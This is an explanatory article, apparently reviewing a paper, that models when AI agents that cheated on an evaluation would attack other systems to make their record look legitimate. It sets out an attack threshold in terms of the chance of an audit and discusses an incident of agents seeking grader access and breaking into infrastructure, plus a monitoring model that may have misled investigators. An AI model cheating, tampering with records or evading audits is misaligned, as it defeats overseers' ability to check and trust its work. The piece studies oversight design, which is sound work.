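The model starts after an agent has obtained an answer by cheating. The agent assigns probability β to the grader checking how the answer was obtained. If the grader checks, the agent gets no credit, but otherwise it passes. The agent can leave its record as it is, or attack other systems to look for a way to make the record look legitimate.

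Let *v* be the rate at which the agent expects an attack to achieve this, including the value it places on helping others do the same. Let *h* be the rate at which it expects an attack to get it shut down with a score of zero. A successful attack helps only if the grader checks, and a shutdown costs the agent something only if it would otherwise have passed. Attacking therefore pays when

β*v* > (1 − β)*h*,

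or equivalently when

β > *h*/(*h* + *v*).

If *v* and *h* are equal, an agent attacks once it estimates that the chance of a check is above 50%. This threshold falls to 20% if altering the record is four times as fast as getting shut down, and rises to 80% if it is a quarter as fast.

A credible audit can therefore do harm when agents can alter the record. Suppose *v* equals *h* and an overseer raises the agents' estimate of the chance of a check from 30% to 90%. Agents that wouldn't have attacked before would now all gain by attacking. If no attack could alter the record, *v* would be zero, and agents that expected any risk of shutdown wouldn't attack however likely they thought a check was, short of certainty. By the paper's own account, this last result is almost true by definition, but it doesn't require the overseer to know what the agents believe.

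Belief in the audit still deters some cheating in the model. An agent that can solve its task honestly would risk a guaranteed pass by reading the answers on the message board, so a higher β gives it more reason not to read them. An agent with an impossible task can't pass honestly, so it doesn't face that risk. The same announcement could therefore discourage the first kind of agent from cheating and encourage the second kind, which has already cheated, to attack.

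In the real incident, the agents had read the published description of the evaluation and correctly concluded that the published grader checked how they got their answers. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this. Of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, the investigators' analysis tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it. This fits the model's explanation of why they attacked, though an agent that wants to know how the grader works doesn't necessarily have a way to defeat it.

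### What one episode can show about the model

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking at any given time. The share then rose to about 92% over roughly 13 hours. The simplest version of the model roughly matched how many agents took part and when the rise began, but it did not match the long steady period, the level after the rise or which agents attacked.

The paper then extends its model to include differences in belief between agents and a series of public discoveries that made attacking more worthwhile. These additions help explain the pattern, but a few leading agents made the discoveries, and the model takes their timing from the incident instead of predicting it. An overseer couldn't have used the model on 8 July to predict that the attack would spread on 11 July.

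Nobody measured β, which is the most important quantity in the model. The basic version has five adjustable parameters and is meant to reproduce six features of one episode, so a good fit would be weak evidence that the explanation is right. About one run in five ended within the same 15 minutes, probably because something outside the agents stopped the runs. This makes it impossible to test some predictions about how an agent's remaining time affects its decision to attack.

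The paper acknowledges that a single worked example can't show that the approach works in general. The example also can't show that protecting the record would have prevented this attack. To find out, OpenAI would have to run similar agents in a sealed environment, giving some a record they could reach and others one they couldn't.

### What incident records leave out

Incident records contain only the violations that somebody found. If investigators know of ten violations, the total was probably about 20 if their methods detect half of all violations, or about 1,000 if they detect 1%. An overseer can't tell from the records alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

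The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its agents' break-ins at three companies only because it searched after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test in which the agents had internet access but had been told they were in a simulation. The many disclosures in the second half of 2026 may therefore reflect more searching as well as more violations.

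Companies also influence what outsiders can find. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose which dates to cover, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But they had only six days at the company, and their remit did not include assessing how well its safeguards worked.

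The investigators' account of what the agents did is more reliable than their account of why. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

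The Hugging Face agents were also working in a test with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have. When OpenAI later tested a model on similar tasks with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is a reason not to apply the July attack rate to ordinary use, but it is little evidence about the effect of audits, because OpenAI changed the agent's instructions and software, not its audit rate.

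In these incidents, the audit rate never changed while everything else stayed the same. OpenAI increased its monitoring after July, but it also isolated its test systems better, changed how it trained its models and introduced new models. Even if violations fell sharply, nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to monitoring. A company could find out by randomly assigning different audit rates to otherwise identical agents, as Olken did with villages, and measuring violations separately from the audits.
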